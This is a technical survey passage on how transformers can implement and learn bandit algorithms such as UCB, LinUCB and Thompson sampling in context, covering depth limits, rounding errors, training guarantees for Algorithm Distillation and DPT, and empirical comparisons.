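There is also a lower bound on these requirements, though it rests on a conjecture. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, provided the number of bits per value grows only as the logarithm of the input length. The gates in a threshold circuit switch on when enough of their inputs are on. Constant depth means that the number of successive gates stays the same as the input gets longer, while the total number of gates may grow polynomially.

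UCB1 is well within this limit. Constant-depth threshold circuits can add long lists of numbers, multiply and divide, which is enough to compute the counts, averages and bonuses. They can also invert a d × d matrix for any fixed d, because this takes a fixed number of such operations. The limit only matters when d grows with the history.

Estimating a weight from a linear bandit's history can then require a long chain of deductions. If an action with 1 in its first feature, −1 in its seventh and zeros elsewhere gives a noiseless reward of 0, the first and seventh weights must be equal. Another pull may link the seventh weight to the third, and so on, until a final pull shows whether the last weight in the chain is 1 or 0. The first weight can be estimated only by following the chain to its end. With enough repetitions of each pull, the ridge penalty hardly affects the estimate.

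Following such chains is as hard as any computation that needs only logarithmic memory, a class that includes everything logarithmic-depth circuits can compute. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that constant-depth threshold circuits are weaker than logarithmic-depth circuits (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹). If so, no fixed number of transformer layers can compute the ridge estimate for every d with polynomial width and logarithmic precision. The argument concerns worst-case histories and doesn't apply to a bandit with five features. It also doesn't show that √T layers are necessary, since logarithmic depth might be enough.

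A model can get around the limit by running its layers more than once. The gradient steps in the LinUCB network all use the same weights, so a looped transformer could store one layer and apply it as often as the horizon requires. This saves parameters but not computing time. In chain of thought, the model writes intermediate results as tokens and reads them back, so each token adds another pass through the network. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that a polynomial number of such tokens is enough for any polynomial-time computation.

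The number of tokens a model needs depends partly on what each token can hold. Anand and colleagues cite earlier results on finding a path in a directed graph with n nodes, a more general version of following a chain. With continuous latent tokens, a constant-depth transformer takes a number of steps proportional to the graph's diameter, while the construction with ordinary tokens takes on the order of n² steps.

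For LinUCB, a latent summary could reduce the work per round to a constant number of layers. After a pull of action a, the inverse of G_t changes by

−(G_t⁻¹a)(G_t⁻¹a)ᵀ / (1 + aᵀG_t⁻¹a).

A network that stores G_t⁻¹ from the previous round needs one matrix-vector product, an inner product, a division and an outer product to update it. The update only adds a term to the stored matrix, so it fits the latent tokens of Anand and colleagues, which change only by addition. But rounding errors stay in the stored inverse, whereas a network that rereads the history recomputes the inverse from scratch every round.

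### Attention type and rounding

Softmax weights never reach zero, so to keep the total weight on m irrelevant tokens below δ, the relevant token's score must be about ln(m/δ) higher than theirs. With δ = 0.001, this gap is about 13.8 for 1,000 irrelevant tokens and 20.7 for a million. The required gap grows slowly with m, but a network with fixed weights can only produce a limited gap, so in a long enough history the irrelevant tokens will get most of the weight.

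The weighted majority construction largely avoids this problem because each round's input has only 4n + 4 tokens. Instead, its errors build up in the latent token from round to round. If they simply add, the sharpness of attention must grow in proportion to ln T to keep the total error constant.

Linear attention passes negative scores through unchanged, so it could perform a gradient step without paired heads. But it can't exclude a token by giving it a large negative score, as the LinUCB network does when it computes the index. Li and colleagues use sigmoid attention, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Fu and colleagues cite several studies in which replacing softmax with ReLU divided by position did not hurt performance, which suggests that softmax and ReLU networks can learn similar tasks.

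The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, and some steps are sensitive to rounding. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that represents whole numbers exactly only up to 256. If a latent token in this format counts an expert's correct predictions in steps of 1, the count gets stuck at 256, because 257 rounds back down. The LinUCB network has a similar problem with positions. Near position 2,000, bfloat16 values are 8 apart, so the head that should pick out only the current token can't separate it from its neighbors.

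Even 32-bit arithmetic can cause rounding errors in the last stage of the LinUCB network. To exclude earlier tokens, each head adds and subtracts a large multiple of the position. In the example with T = 1,000, these terms are about 4 million each. They cancel for the current token and should leave an inner product that is often below 1. But 32-bit numbers near 4 million are 0.25 apart, so if the computer adds the inner product to one large term before subtracting the other, it rounds the result to the nearest 0.25. An arm with nine pulls has a squared width of 0.1, which would round to 0 and remove the arm's entire exploration bonus. Adding the two large terms first avoids the error, but a standard attention layer doesn't guarantee that order.

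### Past the planned horizon

UCB1's regret bound holds for any number of rounds, whereas the constructions of Lin and colleagues are guaranteed only up to the T they were built for. The LinUCB network runs a fixed number of gradient steps, but the condition number keeps growing as rounds accumulate. For example, 440 accelerated steps are about right for T = 1,000. If an action with an entirely new feature becomes available at round 10,000, a network with that many steps computes a confidence width of 0.53 for it, when the correct value is 1.

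Well-explored actions have the opposite problem, because their bonus eventually stops shrinking. The MLP approximates the square root only over the range of inputs that can occur within T rounds, and it returns a constant below that range. In the same example, the smallest width it can return is 0.016, which an arm reaches after about 4,000 pulls. The factor α also depends on T, so the confidence bounds are valid only for the planned number of rounds.

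The other constructions fail more abruptly. In the UCB-VI network, each hidden unit in the division tables responds to a single pair of counts. If a count exceeds the planned number of episodes, none of these units activates, so the network assigns that action no bonus and no possible next state. The general construction for state-update algorithms runs out of blocks, which leaves the latest summary empty.

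The guarantee covers every round up to T, so a designer who doesn't know how long a run will be can build the network for a larger T than they expect to need. For LinUCB, making T ten times as large requires about 3.2 times as many layers, multiplied by a logarithmic factor.

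## What training theory guarantees

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but a network gets its weights from training. Lin and colleagues analyse supervised training, in which a network learns to predict a labelled action from each history. The labels determine which algorithm the best predictor follows, and a network fitted to enough histories earns almost as much reward as that algorithm. But this guarantee requires far more histories than anyone could generate, and it applies only to the weights with the lowest loss, which gradient descent may not find.

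### Two ways to label a history

Training starts with a large number of tasks drawn from some distribution, such as bandits with random win rates. In each task, a context algorithm plays T rounds and leaves a history of actions and rewards. An expert algorithm then supplies a label ā_t for every round. Lin and colleagues write the training problem as a search for the weights θ that maximise

(1/n) Σ_i Σ_t ln p_θ(ā_t | history i before round t),

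where n is the number of histories. In tasks with states, the network also sees the current state.

In Algorithm Distillation (AD; Laskin et al., 2022), the label is the action the context algorithm took. The context algorithm is also the expert, so there are no extra labels to compute. If UCB produced the histories, the network learns to predict UCB's next action. If the context algorithm performs poorly, the network will too, however many histories it trains on.

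The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) followed in 2023. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues train it on histories labeled with the optimal action for each task, which in a bandit is the same arm in every round. They can identify this arm because the win rates of the training tasks are known. The histories may come from random play, demonstrations or another algorithm. In a new task, the network starts with an empty history, then repeatedly samples an action from its output probabilities and adds the result to the history. To make a single decision from a fixed dataset, it takes the most probable action instead.

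If arm A has won 6 of 10 pulls and arm B has won 2 of 4, AD with UCB1 always labels the history B. The DPT label varies, because A is the better arm in some of the tasks that produce this history and B is better in others.

### Why DPT leads to Thompson sampling

Suppose the training tasks are two-armed bandits with win rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Among the tasks that produce the 14-pull history, A is the better arm in 63% and B in 37%. The network receives the same input in all of them, so it has to give the same output. If it gives B a probability of q, its average loss is

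−0.63 ln(1 − q) − 0.37 ln q.

The loss is lowest at q = 0.37, where it is 0.66. An even split gives a loss of 0.69, and a network that puts 99% on A has a loss of 1.71, because its loss is large whenever B is the right answer.

The same calculation works for any history D. Write P(k | D) for the probability that arm k is the best one given D, and q_k for the network's output. The average loss is

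−Σ_k P(k | D) ln q_k = H(P) + KL(P ‖ q),

where H(P) is the entropy of the true probabilities, which the network can't change. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if q equals P and positive otherwise. The best possible predictor therefore gives each arm the probability that it is the best, and sampling from those probabilities is Thompson sampling, with the distribution of training tasks as the prior. The network explores because it is uncertain about the label, although the loss contains no reward for exploring. Under AD, the same argument gives the context algorithm's own action probabilities as the optimum.

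DPT's target doesn't depend on which algorithm produced the histories. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a task M after history D is proportional to

Λ(M) Π_t p₀(a_t | D_{t−1}) p_M(r_t | a_t),

where Λ(M) is the frequency of the task in training, p₀ gives the context algorithm's action probabilities and p_M gives the task's reward probabilities. The context algorithm chooses on the basis of the history alone, so its factors are the same for every task and cancel when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Random play, greedy play and UCB all lead to the same target for the same history.

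The cancellation fails if the context algorithm had information about the task that is not in the history. Suppose a demonstrator knows the better arm and pulls it 70% of the time. Ten pulls of A and four of B then multiply the odds that A is better by (0.7/0.3)⁶, or about 161, which lowers the probability that B is better from 37% to 0.4%. A network trained on such histories learns to treat past actions as evidence about which arm is better. When it later plays on its own, its past actions carry no such information, but it still treats them as evidence, so an early choice of A raises its estimate of the probability that A is better, whatever the reward.

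Lin and colleagues exclude this case by defining the context algorithm as a function of the history. Lee and colleagues allow expert demonstrations in general, but in their bandit experiments the arm favoured in each history is picked at random, regardless of which arm is best, so the cancellation holds.

If the optimal action is unknown, the label has to be estimated from the complete history. Lin and colleagues call this variant approximate DPT. Its target can again depend on the context algorithm. For example, a greedy algorithm that keeps choosing the worse arm leaves a history from which the better arm is hard to identify. Their guarantee for this variant adds an error term for the divergence between the label distribution and the true posterior given the complete history.

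### The guarantee of Lin and colleagues

The loss has the right optimum, but a finite set of histories determines that optimum only approximately, and a network of limited size may not be able to represent it. Theorem 6 of Lin and colleagues bounds the resulting loss of reward. It rests on Assumption A, which requires some weights θ* in the permitted class of networks to satisfy, in every round,

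ln E[ p_expert(ā_t | D_{t−1}) / p_θ*(ā_t | D_{t−1}) ] ≤ ε_real.

Here p_expert is the target derived above, which is the context algorithm for AD and Thompson sampling for DPT. The average is over tasks, labels, and histories generated by the context algorithm. If θ* matches the target exactly, the ratio is always 1 and ε_real is zero.

Theorem 6 assumes this realisability condition, and the constructions for LinUCB and Thompson sampling show that it can be met. The one-sided error bound in the Thompson sampling construction is enough because Assumption A only limits how far the network's probability may fall below the expert's.

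Let θ̂ be the weights that maximise the log-likelihood on n independent histories, and let rewards lie between −1 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, the expected total rewards of the network and the expert differ by at most

c T² √ρ ( √(ln(N_cov T/δ)/n) + √ε_real ),

where c is a universal constant, N_cov is the covering number and ρ is the distribution ratio.

The term with ε_real is the approximation error, and more data does not reduce it. The term with n is the statistical error. It depends on how many distinguishable networks the class contains, since a larger class offers more ways to fit the training histories by accident. The covering number counts them: it is the smallest number of networks such that every network in the class has nearly the same log-probabilities as one of them on all histories. For transformers with L layers, token length D, M heads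 per layer and D′ hidden units, Lin and colleagues prove that ln N_cov is at most of order

L² D (M D + D′),

up to a logarithmic factor. The number of weights accounts for one factor of L. The other appears because each layer can amplify a small change in the weights before it, so a deeper class needs a much finer grid.

The factor T² arises because the network can deviate from the expert in any of T rounds, and each deviation can change every reward that follows.

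The distribution ratio accounts for the difference between the training histories and those the network meets in use. The context algorithm makes the former, while the network's own choices make the latter, and these resemble the expert's if training has worked. The ratio is

ρ = E[ Π_t p_expert(a_t | D_{t−1}) / p₀(a_t | D_{t−1}) ],

averaged over histories that the expert generates. It is 1 for AD, where the two algorithms coincide. For DPT it can be enormous.

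If the expert is deterministic and the training histories come from uniformly random play over K actions, each round multiplies the ratio by K, so it reaches K^T after T rounds. With 10 actions and 200 rounds, that is 10²⁰⁰. Thompson sampling is random, so its factor per round is smaller at first. On the 14-pull history, its probabilities of 0.63 and 0.37 give a factor of only 2 × (0.63² + 0.37²) ≈ 1.07. As the algorithm becomes sure of the best arm, the factor approaches K, which is 2 in this example. This fits a simulation by Lin and colleagues in which a network trained only on random play matched Thompson sampling for about the first 30 rounds.

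If half of the training histories come from the expert, the ratio is at most 2 whatever the horizon, which removes the problem. For DPT, the expert is Thompson sampling with the correct prior, but anyone who can run it on the training tasks could distil it directly with AD. Lin and colleagues therefore also suggest using histories from other good algorithms that resemble the expert.

### How many histories the bounds require

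For AD with soft LinUCB, Theorem 9 combines the construction, the training bound and LinUCB's own regret bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained network's average regret over the task distribution is at most of order

d√T ln T + T² √(ln(N_cov T/δ)/n), with ln N_cov at most of order T^3.5 d² K³,

again up to logarithmic factors. The first term is LinUCB's regret and the second is the cost of learning it from data. With the construction's error at 1/T³, the approximation term in Theorem 6 comes to √T and disappears into the first term.

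Theorem 11 is the counterpart for DPT:

d√T ln(Td) + √ρ T² √(ln(N_cov T/δ)/n), with ln N_cov at most of order T^(5/4) K² d (M₀ + K√T d).

M₀ is the unspecified size of the MLP that computes the arm probabilities. The permitted approximation error is now 1/(ρT³), so a large distribution ratio requires a more accurate network as well as more data. The Thompson sampling construction fails on a small share of histories, so the proof makes that share small enough that the n training histories probably include none where it fails.

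Lin and colleagues' linear bandit experiment has T = 200 rounds, d = 5 features and 10 actions. The table shows how many histories are needed to reduce the training term to d√T ≈ 71, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last row applies the covering bound to an eight-layer network like the one they trained, with four heads, token length 32 and 128 hidden units.

| Class of networks | ln N_cov | Histories required |
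|---|---|---|
| LinUCB by AD, as Theorem 9 states it | 3 × 10¹² | 9 × 10¹⁷ |
| LinUCB by AD, from the layer sizes directly | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Thompson sampling by DPT, ρ = 2, leaving out M₀ | 3 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Eight-layer network, by AD | 5 × 10⁵ | 2 × 10¹¹ |

Theorem 9 requires about ten trillion times as many histories as the 10⁵ used in the experiment, and doubling the horizon multiplies that requirement by about 90. Lin and colleagues prove a similar bound for UCB-VI, the planning algorithm for tasks with states. With 10 states, five actions and 100 episodes of 10 steps, the bound's training term exceeds the largest possible total reward until there are about 10²⁰ histories.

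### Loose bounds and practical sizes

These are upper limits, and training can need far less data than the bound requires, since Lin and colleagues' network came close to LinUCB with 10⁵ histories. That result doesn't confirm Theorem 9, which concerns networks of the constructed size, far deeper than the eight-layer network they trained. No construction shows that an eight-layer network satisfies Assumption A with a small ε_real. Even if one did, the training term for that network at 10⁵ histories would be about 90,000, far more than the largest possible difference in total reward between two policies over 200 rounds, which is 400.

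Some of the excess comes from the method of proof. For AD, a standard argument compares complete histories, treating each as a single sample, instead of adding up errors round by round. This replaces T² with T and divides the required number of histories by T², which is 40,000 here. For the eight-layer network, the requirement drops to about four million histories, ignoring constants and logarithms. The impossibly large requirements therefore come largely from the size of the constructed networks and the factor T².

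A bound for pure prediction gives an idea of how much less data is necessary without exploration. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study regression with a simple network that averages m learned features over the examples and applies an MLP to the average. They bound the squared gap between this network and the Bayes-optimal predictor by, up to logarithms,

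m^(−2α/d′) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

where N is the number of training prompts, p the examples per prompt, d′ the number of inputs plus one, and α measures the smoothness of the target. With five inputs, a Lipschitz target (α = 1), 100,000 prompts and 200 examples each, the best choice of m makes this about 0.03. That is informative if the outputs are of order 1 and the hidden constants are moderate. The gap shrinks with pN because every example supplies fresh information. In a bandit, the examples depend on earlier choices, and an error changes what the network observes next, so the result doesn't carry over.

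Lin and colleagues prove that, at a fixed horizon, the amount of data AD needs grows polynomially with the number of features, actions and rounds. This is a meaningful result about learnability, but it can't provide a guarantee for a network of practical size.

A test on fresh data can give a better guarantee. For AD, one can run the teacher on new tasks and measure κ, the average difference between the network's log-loss and the teacher's, summed over a whole history. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected total rewards of the two over T rounds differ by at most T√(κ/2). With κ = 0.01 and T = 200, that is about 14. This calculation doesn't need a covering number or a construction, and it applies to any weights, however they were trained. But it evaluates one finished network, so it can't predict whether training will succeed.

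### Convergence of gradient training

Theorems 6, 9 and 11 describe the exact maximiser of the log-likelihood. Finding it is a nonconvex problem, and gradient descent could stop at worse weights even with unlimited data. Proofs about the training process itself exist only for much simpler networks and targets.

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, study a single layer of linear attention with one head. Their main target is SARSA, a relative of temporal-difference (TD) learning that estimates the value of state-action pairs by ⟨w, φ(s, a)⟩, where φ is a vector of known features. After n moves, it changes the weights to

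w + (α/n) Σ_i δ_i φ_i, with δ_i = r_{i+1} + γ⟨w, φ_{i+1}⟩ − ⟨w, φ_i⟩,

where φ_i holds the features of the i-th state and action, α is the step size and γ is the discount factor.

The token for each move contains φ_i, γφ_{i+1} and the reward, and a last token contains 1 and the current w. With the right weights, the query-key matrix turns the last token into (−w, w, 1). The inner product of this vector with a move's token is δ_i, and the value matrix returns αφ_i, so the layer outputs exactly the new w. Code outside the network uses w to choose actions, collects more moves and calls the network again.

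Multiplying the query-key matrix by a constant and dividing the value matrix by the same constant leaves the output unchanged, so the correct weights form a curve. Liang and Lai train the layer to minimise the squared distance between its output and SARSA's update. They prove that if the weights start close enough to the curve, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) converges to a point on the curve, and the loss falls exponentially.

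The theorem requires certain blocks of the matrices to start at zero, where they remain. Features, rewards and w must be bounded, and the training tasks must vary enough to reveal an error in any direction. The effects of errors in the two matrices must not cancel out. Liang and Lai argue that random tasks generally meet the conditions on the data, and they check these conditions numerically for their own experiments.

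The requirement on the starting point is much stricter. By a rough calculation with the experiment's settings, the weights must start less than 0.001 from the curve, but small random weights start about 4.5 away. Starting close enough would require already knowing the solution.

Training nevertheless succeeded when the relevant blocks started from random weights. Liang and Lai trained the network with Adam on 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions. The learned blocks reached a cosine similarity of 1.000 to the constructed ones, and on 100 new tasks the network's returns closely followed SARSA's. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only once the weights are close to the constructed ones, although training also worked from much further away. When they replaced linear attention, a network with two ReLU heads matched the teacher, but networks with one ReLU head or softmax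 attention fell short. This fits the constructions, in which ReLU attention needs paired heads to handle negative errors.

Liang and Lai prove a similar result for actor-critic, a method that learns a policy alongside a value estimate and uses the TD error to update both. The proof assumes that outside code computes the gradient of each action's log-probability and puts it in the prompt. When they supplied the raw policy features instead, the trained network no longer recovered the exact update.

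In both cases, the network learns how to update estimates but does not learn to explore. In the experiments, the code takes a random action 10% of the time, and no part of the target rewards uncertainty. The proof that training converges to the solution applies only when training starts nearby, but it goes beyond the earlier theory by Wang and colleagues for TD learning.

*Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one layer of linear attention that performs a TD step, writes the new value weights into a token and reads them back for the next step. The paper proves that, at inference, the trained network's error shrinks geometrically with the number of generated tokens, down to a floor set by the length of the history.

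The constructed weights provably reach the lowest possible value of a TD-based loss as the number of steps goes to infinity. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent finds them. They are also not the only optimum, because the theorem holds for a range of step sizes, each with different weights. In the accompanying experiment, training on 5,000 tasks with 16 steps per task produced matrices close to the constructed pattern. The network again only evaluates a given policy.

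In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, Zhang and Cao (2026) study supervised classification. They train one softmax attention layer, starting from zero weights, to imitate a single gradient step on an exponential loss. They prove that gradient descent on the average loss over all training problems converges if the data are Gaussian and each prompt has enough examples. However, the trained layer divides the gradient by the current value of the exponential loss, which the step it was trained to imitate does not do.

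The teacher weights the i-th example by exp(−⟨θ, z_i⟩), where θ is the current classifier and z_i is the example's features multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. Softmax attention produces the same weights divided by their sum, so a single layer computes a normalised step. On the training problems, a normalised step of the right size almost equals the teacher's step. This is because the starting θ is a random direction, and in high dimensions the loss there is nearly the same for every problem, about 1.65 for features with variance 1.

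The two rules produce different steps when Zhang and Cao apply the trained layer repeatedly. Once the loss has fallen to 0.0165, the network's step is 100 times as large as the teacher's would be. The larger steps help here, because normalised steps keep making progress where plain gradient steps become tiny. But the example also shows that imitation can converge to an algorithm that differs from the teacher's, even when the two agree on the training data. A network distilled from UCB could likewise match UCB on the training histories and depart from it on longer ones.

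None of these convergence proofs covers UCB or Thompson sampling. Liang and Lai say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first convergence guarantee for in-context reinforcement learning. If they are right, nobody had proved before May 2026 that gradient training converges to either algorithm. A proof for the LinUCB construction would have to account for many layers training together, including an MLP that learns the square root in the exploration bonus.

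## How small transformers trained on bandits compare with UCB and Thompson sampling

Transformers with four to twelve layers, trained from scratch on simulated bandits, reach about the same regret as UCB or Thompson sampling over a few hundred rounds, and sometimes lower regret. They use far fewer layers and training histories than the proofs require. Most of the evidence comes from tasks that closely resemble the training tasks.

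### The first experiments

In 2022, Laskin and colleagues introduced Algorithm Distillation (AD), which imitates another algorithm. In 2023, Lee and colleagues tested the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which predicts optimal actions, directly against UCB and Thompson sampling.

The basic task has five arms. Each arm's mean is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the rewards have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. On 200 new bandits, the network matched both UCB and Thompson sampling over 500 rounds. The plot's regret axis ends at 20, whereas uniformly random play would have an average regret of about 167.

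The baselines were strong. Lee and colleagues tried several bonuses for UCB and kept the best, √(1/N), which at this noise level is 3.3 standard errors of an arm's average reward. Thompson sampling used the correct noise level and a Gaussian prior with the correct mean and variance, although the true prior was uniform.

The table compares the two bandit experiments on DPT with the simulation by Lin and colleagues, in which AD learned from LinUCB.

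| | DPT, ordinary bandit | DPT, linear bandit | AD, linear bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Lee and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
| Arms | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Features per arm | – | 2 | 5 |
| Rounds | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Histories | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Rule that made the histories | Random, often favouring one arm | Thompson sampling | LinUCB |
| Labels | Best arm | Best arm | LinUCB's action |
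| Layers / heads / token length | 4 / 4 / 32 | 4 / 4 / 32 | 8 / 4 / 32 |
| Regret | Matches UCB and Thompson sampling | Nearly matches LinUCB | Close to LinUCB |

### Structure that the training histories ignored

In the linear DPT experiment, each arm has two features that stay the same in every task. Each task draws two new weights, which combine with the features to set the arms' average rewards. The network's input includes which arm was pulled but not its features. The training histories came from Thompson sampling, which treated the ten arms as unrelated and learned about each one separately. A learner that knows the features can estimate all ten averages from pulls of two suitable arms, because only the two weights are unknown.

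The trained network had much lower regret than the Thompson sampling that produced its data, and nearly matched LinUCB, which was given the features. The best arm depends on the two weights, so the labels contain structure that Thompson sampling did not use when it generated the histories. To predict the labels well, the network has to learn which arms tend to be good together. A network trained by AD on the same histories would at best have matched the Thompson sampling that produced them.

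The ten feature vectors never changed, so the network could have learned the relations among these ten arms without learning a general method for linear bandits. It could detect a change in the features only through the rewards, whereas LinUCB takes the features as an input and works with any set.

Lee and colleagues also compared the two kinds of labels in Dark Room, where an agent must find a hidden goal on a 10 × 10 grid. They trained on 80 goals and tested on the other 20. Given a history of random play with an average return of 1.1, DPT achieved a return of 61.5. AD did worse, even though they trained it to predict actions from 100 episodes later, a technique from the original AD work that speeds up learning. AD learns to improve on the behaviour in the history, but not necessarily to jump to the best policy.

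To rule out better data as the explanation, they trained a version of DPT on histories and action labels from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that also generated AD's training data. This version still beat AD and matched the DPT trained on optimal actions.

### Four or eight layers instead of thousands

The formula in the LinUCB proof gives about 4,800 layers for 1,000 rounds and roughly 2,000 for 200 rounds. Lin and colleagues trained on 200 rounds with an eight-layer network. The proof needs its depth to keep the error small on every possible history. Low average regret requires far fewer layers, because a network can be inaccurate on unusual histories, or misjudge a bonus and still make the same choice.

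The trained networks may also have enough layers for a method that needs less computation, such as counting for ordinary bandits or the conjugate gradient method for linear ones. We can't tell from the regret curves whether they use either method.

Lee and colleagues leave position information out of DPT because the order of past pulls doesn't matter. The network can still recover the number of pulls from an extra token that marks the query. With equal attention over all tokens, this token gets a weight of 1/15 after 14 pulls and 1/1,401 after 1,400. Without it, equal attention would give no sign of how many pulls there are.

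The effect of network size depends on the task. In Dark Room, Lee and colleagues found little difference between two and eight layers, or between token lengths of 16 and 128. Training on 10,000 histories instead of 100,000 hurt performance, but increasing the number to 200,000 made little difference.

*Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested transformers with 4, 8 and 12 layers on dynamic pricing, where a seller sets prices without knowing how demand responds. More layers helped on problems with 4, 10 and 20 features. The transformer's lead over the best standard algorithm also grew with the number of features, though this could partly be because the standard algorithms do worse on larger problems. A 12-layer transformer beat recurrent LSTM networks of 5 and 12 layers on the same task.

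### Training on the network's own histories

When DPT is used, its input histories come from its own choices rather than from the rule that generated its training data. The distribution ratio, which measures this mismatch, can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. Wang and colleagues reduce the mismatch by adding the network's own histories to the training data. For the first 50 of 130 training iterations, a fixed rule generates all the histories. After that, the fixed rule generates a third of them and the current network generates the rest, in new simulated tasks. The labels are always the optimal actions. The best prediction for a given history is the same whether the fixed rule or a version of the network generated it, so the training target stays fixed even though each update changes the data for the next one, which could make training unstable.

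The change clearly lowered regret on 20-armed bandits, linear bandits and the newsvendor problem, in which a seller decides how much stock to order. It also helped when Wang and colleagues applied it to the DPT architecture on 20-armed bandits. Results were similar when the fixed rule generated 10%, 33% or 66% of the histories in the second phase, and got worse only at 90%. Replacing the fixed rule with UCB, or with an equal mixture of the two, led to about the same final performance.

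Their bound on the prediction loss contains the term

κ T W(fixed rule, network),

where κ is the share of histories from the fixed rule, T is the number of rounds and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of histories. Lowering κ shrinks this term, and a second term stays small if the network that made the other histories resembles the final one. The bound avoids the exponential ratio by assuming that small changes in a history cause only limited changes in the loss. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the constant in this assumption could be very large for a transformer, so the bound explains the benefit of mixing without predicting its size.

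### How a trained network can beat the standard algorithms

Wang and colleagues trained a network that had lower regret than the standard algorithms on 20-armed bandits with 100 rounds. It also beat the usual methods for linear bandits, pricing and the newsvendor problem. They attribute this mainly to knowledge of the task distribution and to greedier play over a short horizon.

The network was trained on many tasks from the same distribution as the test tasks, while the standard algorithms start each task without that experience. This advantage is greatest when there are few possible tasks. In one experiment, training and testing used the same four environments. A network trained on them only has to identify which of the four it is in, rather than estimate 20 separate means.

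The short horizon hurts algorithms designed for long runs. If a player spreads 100 pulls evenly over 20 arms, each arm gets five. The UCB1 bonus for an arm with five pulls is √(2 ln 100 / 5) ≈ 1.36, which is more than the full range of a reward between 0 and 1. UCB1 would spend most of the run exploring and have hardly any rounds left to use the results.

The network also works on tasks that violate a standard algorithm's assumptions. Wang and colleagues trained it on pricing and newsvendor tasks with two types of demand function, linear and square. The network beat algorithms that assume linear demand, most clearly when some or all of the test tasks had square demand.

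Knowledge of the task distribution doesn't explain all of the network's advantage. Wang and colleagues also compared the network with posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling, which was given the correct prior over the four environments. The network still had lower regret on 20-armed bandits because it chose better actions in the early rounds.

This is possible because Thompson sampling doesn't minimise regret over a fixed number of rounds. Suppose arm A has won 6 of 10 pulls, arm B has won 2 of 4, and only one pull remains. With uniform priors, A wins with probability 0.583 and B with probability 0.5. Thompson sampling still picks B 37% of the time, which lowers the chance of winning to 0.553. Always picking A is better, because no later pull can use what exploring B would reveal.

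The result also shows that the network doesn't do exactly the posterior sampling that the theory of DPT predicts. If its regret is reliably lower than that of posterior sampling, either its outputs differ from the posterior probabilities or it doesn't sample its actions from them.

When actions are continuous, the same training idea can produce a policy that never explores. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the optimal actions that are still plausible. Wang and colleagues give a pricing example with two equally likely demand curves, 2 − a and 0.8 − 0.2a, where a is the price. The best prices are 1 and 2, so the network charges 1.5. Average demand at that price is 0.5 under both curves, so sales provide no information about which curve is correct. The network therefore keeps charging 1.5 forever, losing 0.25 per round under the first curve or 0.05 under the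 second.

They didn't observe this failure in their trained networks. They attribute this to small prediction errors, which move the price away from 1.5 and make the two curves distinguishable. The problem doesn't arise in the same way with a finite set of arms, because the network samples its actions.

### Training to identify the best arm

Some tasks require finding the best arm quickly, regardless of the rewards collected along the way. Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025) train transformers to do this in *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*. Their system, In-Context Pure Explorer (ICPE), decides which arm to pull next, when to stop and which arm to name as the best.

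ICPE uses two networks. The first learns to predict the best arm from the history, with essentially the same loss as DPT. The second learns by reinforcement learning which arm to pull. Its reward is −1 for each pull and, when it stops, λ times the highest probability that the first network assigns to any arm. Training raises λ when the answers are wrong too often and lowers it when they are more accurate than necessary. The second network therefore learns to pull an arm for the information it provides, whereas DPT explores only because its prediction of the best arm is uncertain.

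Russo and colleagues tested ICPE on bandits with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, a gap of at least 0.4 between the best arm and the next, and a target accuracy of 90%. It used fewer pulls than Track-and-Stop and Top-Two sampling, two established methods for identifying the best arm, but those methods were more accurate because their stopping rules are conservative. ICPE could also learn from its training tasks that the gap was never below 0.4, which makes it safe to stop sooner.

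A more informative comparison uses ICPE's prediction network to choose the pulls too, by pulling the arm it predicts is most likely to be the best. This DPT-style version also needed few pulls on average, but some runs were very long, and its accuracy fell below 90% when there were many arms. Predicting the best arm well is therefore not enough to choose the pulls that help identify it.

The difference is clearest when rewards have no noise and the number of pulls equals the number of arms. The solution is to pull each arm once, as UCB1 does at the start of every run. ICPE learned to do this and found the best arm almost every time, while the DPT-style version did much worse as the number of arms grew. With ten arms, uniformly random pulls would miss the best arm in 35% of runs.

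ICPE can also discover strategies unlike UCB or Thompson sampling. In one task, the average reward of a known arm encodes which arm is best. ICPE learned to read this code and had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, even though it wasn't trained to minimize regret. The standard algorithms had no access to the code, so the result shows the value of learning hidden structure, not that ICPE explores better in an ordinary bandit.

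In another task, each guess at a hidden number reveals whether the guess was too high or too low. With 256 possible numbers, ICPE found the number in all 100 test tasks and never needed more than eight guesses, the same maximum as binary search.

The method requires a finite list of possible answers. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) takes up the continuous case.

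### Outside the training conditions

Changing the reward distribution has not hurt performance much so far. Lee and colleagues trained DPT with a noise level of 0.3 and tested it at 0 and 0.5, and its regret stayed comparable to that of the standard algorithms. It also performed well with win-or-loss rewards, which it had not seen in training. This change is milder than it seems, because the standard deviation of a win-or-loss reward is at most 0.5.

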